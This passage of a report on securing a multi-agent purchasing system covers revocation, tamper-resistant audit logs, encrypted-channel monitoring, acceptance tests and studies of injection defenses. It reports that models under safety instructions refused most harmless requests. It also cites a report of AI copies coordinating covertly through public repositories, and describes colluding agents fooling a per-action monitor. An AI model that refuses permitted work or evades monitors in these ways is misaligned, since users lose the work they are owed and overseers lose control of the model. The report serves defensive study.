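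The buyer could shorten the tokens, limit the requests per token, or have the booking service check each request with the decision service:

| Method | Requests after detection | Total | If the decision service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with ten minutes left | 300 | 420 | Agents keep working until their tokens expire |
| Five-minute tokens | Up to 150 | Up to 270 | The same, but all work stops within five minutes |
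| Quota of 50 requests per token | Up to 50 | Up to 170 | Each agent uses up its quota, then stops |
| Live check on every request | Almost none | About 120 | The booking service must refuse everything or stop checking |

None of these methods affects the 120 requests that T sent before anyone noticed. Halving the detection time would save 60 of them.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared similar methods in a simulation. An agent made 100 requests per time step, and its authority ended at the start:

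| Method | Limit on unauthorized requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last 60 steps | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| A check every 23 steps | Rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice, with a five-step network delay | Rate × network delay | 500 |
| Quota of 50 | 50 | 50 |

The quota is the only limit that doesn't grow with the agent's speed. The simulator follows the same rules as the formulas, so matching results mainly show that the program works. The prediction for periodic checks assumes a delay of one step, but the scenario uses five.

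Quotas worked less well with slower agents. In a banking scenario, a quota of 60 per credential allowed about 32 unauthorized requests on average, compared with 30 for expiring tokens and 15 for immediate notice. Similarly, a quota of 500 would never take effect if T could send only 300 requests before its token expired. Smaller quotas require more frequent renewals. An agent has to renew after 2% of its requests, or one in 50, with a quota of 50, and after one in 10 with a quota of 10.

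As Parakhin acknowledges, a quota limits the number of requests, not the harm they do. An attacker with 50 requests left can use one to redirect a shipment. The buyer should give dangerous actions their own, much smaller quotas.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a short token lifetime of about five minutes, but notes that each refresh delays the work. Checking each token with a revocation service also adds a network step.

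Live checks are the best choice for payments and address changes, and the services should refuse those requests when they can't reach the decision service. Otherwise, an attacker could keep T's access by taking the decision service offline. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) applies the same principle to its own components. Any core component can deny a request, but several must agree to approve it, so a compromised component can stop work but can't grant access alone. For low-risk requests, such as reading a delivery status, the buyer could accept a decision that is a few minutes old. The buyer's staff should also be able to block T directly at each service, in case an attack happens during an outage.

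### Every place where access has to end

Revoking a token doesn't stop work already started under it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who successfully cancels a task and revokes its token, then sees the program exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and another agent later acts on it.

The buyer therefore needs a list of everything T holds or has set in motion:

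| What T has | What the buyer must do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and certificates | Revoke them and refuse renewals | Requests that a service has already accepted |
| Group keys | Have a member remove T from each MLS group | Messages T has already read |
| Subscriptions | Delete them at the broker and close T's connections | Messages the broker has already delivered |
| Shared memory | End T's access and set aside the notes it contributed to | Copies in other agents' notes |
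| Tokens that T delegated | Revoke them at every service that accepts them | Work that their holders have started |
| Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and callbacks | Cancel each one at the service that would run it | Jobs at services that can't confirm a cancellation |

Shared memory is easy to forget because T's notes can still affect other agents after T has gone. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a system that saves a record whenever agents solve a task, then shows every agent the three most similar records before the next task. A malicious member can plant a false "correction" in such a record, and later agents may trust it more because it comes from a task that succeeded. If each note lists its contributors, the buyer can find the notes T influenced.

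The buyer also has to avoid revoking too much access. Suppose a warehouse agent reserves loading docks for T under one delegation and for B under another. Revoking the first should not end the second. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the withdrawn delegation, not the whole agent, and to leave the agent active if it has authority by another route. Zhu and Wang add that the warehouse agent must explicitly switch to B's authority for any shared work, because otherwise it could finish T's job under B's name.

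Their protocol first stops new authority from being issued, then has each service block further actions under the old authority. It also accounts for messages in transit between services, since the sender's and receiver's queues can both look empty while a message is on its way. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a freight company's system doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, and waiting longer doesn't turn it into a success.

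In a small test without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or stopped new authority. It did not go through in four runs that also blocked it at its destination, including one after a restart. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, says a full defense claim should state what the operator can revoke or repair and how the system verifies the repair.

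If T has read a warehouse entry code, the buyer also has to change the code.

### A log that blamed the wrong agent

To learn what T did, the buyer needs a log that T couldn't falsify. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested such a log in Connexin, their own system for clinical research. Each agent runs in a separate container, and a relay checks every message against a policy and records it. The system had passed its own verification tests.

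The researchers then gave an attacker full control of one worker agent and ran up to twelve attacks 100 times each. The relay blocked all 500 attempts to bypass it or use a forbidden route. The other 600 attempts all succeeded, including impersonation, replayed messages, and reading another agent's mailbox or the log itself. The log recorded all 100 impersonated messages as coming from the reviewer agent, which had not sent them, and reading another agent's mailbox left no record.

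The cause was that the relay believed the name in each message. The repair took about 80 lines of code:

- The relay identifies each caller by its own credential.
- It rejects repeated requests and those outside a 30-second window.
- Agents can read only their own mailboxes, and only the operator can read the log.
- The containers have no route to the internet.

The repaired version blocked all 1,200 attempts and logged refused requests under the credential used to make them. For a small message, the relay's median delay compared with direct sending rose from 0.29 to 0.53 milliseconds.

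The researchers knew these attacks when they wrote the repairs, so the result confirms the fixes but provides little evidence about other attacks. They also assumed that nobody had compromised the relay or the machine it ran on. Even so, the buyer should check the log entries after each attack, as the researchers did, as well as whether the attack failed.

### Watching conversations that are encrypted

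End-to-end encryption keeps the broker from reading prices, but it also keeps the buyer's security team from reading a planted instruction as it passes. The buyer has four main ways to keep a record, and each one gives somebody new powers:

| Design | Who can read the record | Who can alter it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor as a declared group member | The monitor's operator | The operator, though changes to signed messages are detectable | The operator, or a broker that doesn't deliver to the monitor |
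| A gateway that decrypts | The gateway's operator | The operator, and without signatures nobody can tell | The gateway's operator |
| Logs kept by the endpoints | Each company, for its own agents | Each company, though the other side may hold a signed copy | Each company |
| A monitor inside protected hardware | Whoever the approved program reports to | An attacker who breaks the program or the hardware | The machine's operator, by switching it off |

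A declared monitor appears on the member list, so the other agents know about it. It should be able to read but not post, and every message's reader set must include it. A declared monitor suits the internal channel with B, F and L, but S1 might reasonably object to the buyer's monitor in a group where S1 discusses its own pickups with T.

A gateway is the simplest to install because the agents don't need new software. But it removes end-to-end protection, and an intruder in the gateway can read every conversation. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives the example of a credit score that passes through three intermediate agents, which can all read it unless the sender encrypts it.

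With endpoint logs, B's software saves each message after decrypting it. A compromised T could delete or invent entries in its own log, but it couldn't change B's copy of a message that T had signed. Software separate from the agent should keep the log. Budzyn and colleagues describe AgentSight, a tool that captures an agent's encrypted traffic from inside the operating system and links the model's replies to the programs and files the agent then uses. Whoever controls that operating system can still tamper with the record.

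With protected hardware, a monitor can run on a machine whose operator shouldn't see the messages. A trusted execution environment keeps a program's memory hidden from the operating system and the cloud provider. Through remote attestation, the hardware proves which program is running and in what configuration. B, F and L could check this proof before giving the monitor any keys. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms. Intel SGX protects selected parts of a program, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to the memory of the graphics chip that runs the model.

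Attestation doesn't establish that the program works well. If the monitor is a language model, a planted instruction could mislead it as easily inside the hardware as outside. External tools and storage usually stay outside the hardware's protection, and the chips can leak information through timing. Forough and colleagues found no broadly established framework that protects a whole chain of agents this way.

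An outside auditor can sometimes assess risk without reading the messages. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) presents SealCall, in which an audit service computes a risk score from encrypted data. The user's system keeps the plaintext, interprets the score and decides whether to release the agent's action. This protects the user's privacy but adds computation and network traffic.

The buyer can oversee its dealings with suppliers without breaking encryption, because B takes part in those conversations. The buyer could keep B's signed messages in a log outside B's control and add a declared monitor to the internal channel. The log will contain both suppliers' prices, so no supplier may read it, and B, F and L don't need to.

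All four designs miss messages that agents exchange elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warns that coordination can look like harmless conversation even to someone who sees every message.

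People also have to be able to use the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends picking finished jobs at random and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If the buyer's staff can't explain how an ordinary order reached S1, they are unlikely to be able to explain how a fraudulent one did.

### An acceptance test

Before the agents handle real orders, the buyer should test each control with an attack and a similar legitimate task:

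| Control | Attack that must fail | Task that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rules | S1 sends F a payment request | S1 sends B an invoice |
| Replay protection | The broker delivers B's order for 500 parts twice | B deliberately orders another 500 |
| Removal | T uses its old token, group keys and subscriptions after the buyer removes it | A replacement for T joins and gets the current pickup time |
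| Delegation | T asks for a $650 delivery under a $400 limit, or signs itself a higher limit | T books a $300 delivery |
| Disclosure | S1 asks B to "just confirm" S2's price, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about it | B tells S1 that it won the contract |
| Payment approval | F requests a payment with one approval, or with two from the same approver | F requests a payment with two valid approvals |

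A system that refuses everything would pass the tests in the middle column, so the last column matters just as much. The testers should hold real credentials for T and B, since a compromised agent would have them. They should repeat the removal tests after restarting the services, and again while the decision service is down.

Testers should count the payments and bookings that the services completed, not those the models requested. To check for disclosure, they have to read every message B sent, including those to other agents. After each attack, the log should show which agent made the attempt.

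### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the buyer runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The buyer can therefore be fairly confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. *ORBIT*, a framework for testing teams of agents (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), reports an upper limit of 2.3% after no successes in 160 trials. This is higher than the 1.9% given by the calculation above because it comes from a more cautious, two-sided interval.

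The trials have to be independent. Testers who run one attack 300 times, changing only the supplier's name, learn only about that attack. Alzahrani and Alaskar's 100 repetitions also add little, because a relay with fixed rules usually treats identical requests alike.

The bound also applies only to attacks chosen the way the testers chose them. If one message in 10,000 gets past B's defenses, a random sample of 300 would miss all such messages about 97% of the time. But instead of choosing messages at random, S1 can study B's replies, adjust its wording until something works, and then use that message every time.

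*The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defenses can both score zero in a fixed test but offer very different guarantees, because a safety prompt depends on the model complying with it and a gate outside the model doesn't. The study therefore adds attackers who get three rounds to rewrite a failed attack using the reason it was refused, and one who knows the system prompt and the blocked keywords. The buyer should give its own testers the same advantages.

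### Fourteen attacks on six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) reports one of the largest improvements from combining several defenses. Paul and Nandy built a team of six agents to analyze financial documents. The agents coordinated the work, retrieved documents, ran code, analyzed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker could plant text in what the agents read but didn't control the agents.

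The researchers tested 14 attack vectors, or ways of getting an instruction into the system, with 50 malicious texts for each. Three vectors used the user's input, four used the output of tools, four used messages between agents, and three manipulated the coordinating agent. The defenses were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters at each agent's boundary, tool access limited by role, and detection of unusual communication. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

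| Defense | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The table supports using several defenses, because each one barely reduced the success of at least one kind of attack. The exact figures are less reliable. Averaging over the 14 vectors reproduces the 31.2%, but the same calculation gives 3.2% for the defended system, not the reported 4.2%. Some of the defended rates also don't match a whole number of successes out of 50 texts per vector.

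The baseline is high partly because the study reports the worst result among three models for each vector. All three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024. The researchers refined their attacks to get past the safety prompts but didn't adapt them to the four new defenses. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better.

Signing would stop forged messages, but Paul and Nandy also credit it with stopping harmful output from a compromised agent. That second effect is hard to explain, because a compromised agent's signatures are still valid. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the attacker has the signing secret and a separate policy must still block the action.

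The study also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed. Its boundary filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of harmless 15-message jobs would have at least one message flagged. The added delay was 225 milliseconds on a 4.8-second job. Paul and Nandy presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

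### What security costs in cooperation

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the effect on ordinary work. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction designed to cause an explosion. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words.

The researchers tried two kinds of defense. One added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. Each came in a version where the agent only refuses and one where it also warns the others. In a separate experiment, they measured how often agents accepted harmless but unusual requests:

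| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to refuse and warn | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Almost all of the "tax", or lost cooperation, came from the safety instructions. With instructions to refuse and warn, one version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. A purchasing agent this cautious would probably refuse a supplier's request to move a delivery to another gate. The false memories improved safety with no measurable loss of cooperation.

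These results cover five older OpenAI models, simple attacks and 36 runs for each combination of model and defense. Even a model with no explosions in 36 runs could have a true explosion rate of about 8%. Peigné and colleagues point out that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

Hagag and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on shared software projects. In one set of runs, a single compromised agent tried to slip in vulnerabilities, and in another, two agents colluded:

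| Defense | Success of one compromised agent | Success of two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarizes tool output | 48% | 24% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The monitor failed against collusion because each agent's actions looked harmless separately. The buyer would have the same problem if S1 and S2 fixed their prices, since each bid would look like an ordinary quote. To detect this, the buyer would have to compare bids across suppliers and over time.

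The second model was the only defense that detectably hurt the agents' work. It reduced the share of software issues they resolved by 9.2 percentage points, because its summaries left out useful details. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. A less sensitive setting removed the false alarms but let the compromised agent succeed 30% of the time instead of 12%. Retrying might be harmless in software work, but a supplier may not hold an offer open while B tries again. These attacks used fixed texts, so the defenses may do worse against an attacker who adapts.

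Agents can be made more secure without becoming less useful. In tests of single agents, *Kairos* (2026) reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without the defense. Two other defenses also reduced attacks, but with them the agent completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. Access checks outside the model can also add little delay. SAGA added less than 0.6% to task time.

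The choice of model made the largest difference that Hagag and colleagues measured. With no defense, single agents carried out between 0% and 27% of harmful browser requests, depending on the model. The buyer should therefore repeat the whole acceptance test whenever it changes a model, even if the rules stay the same.
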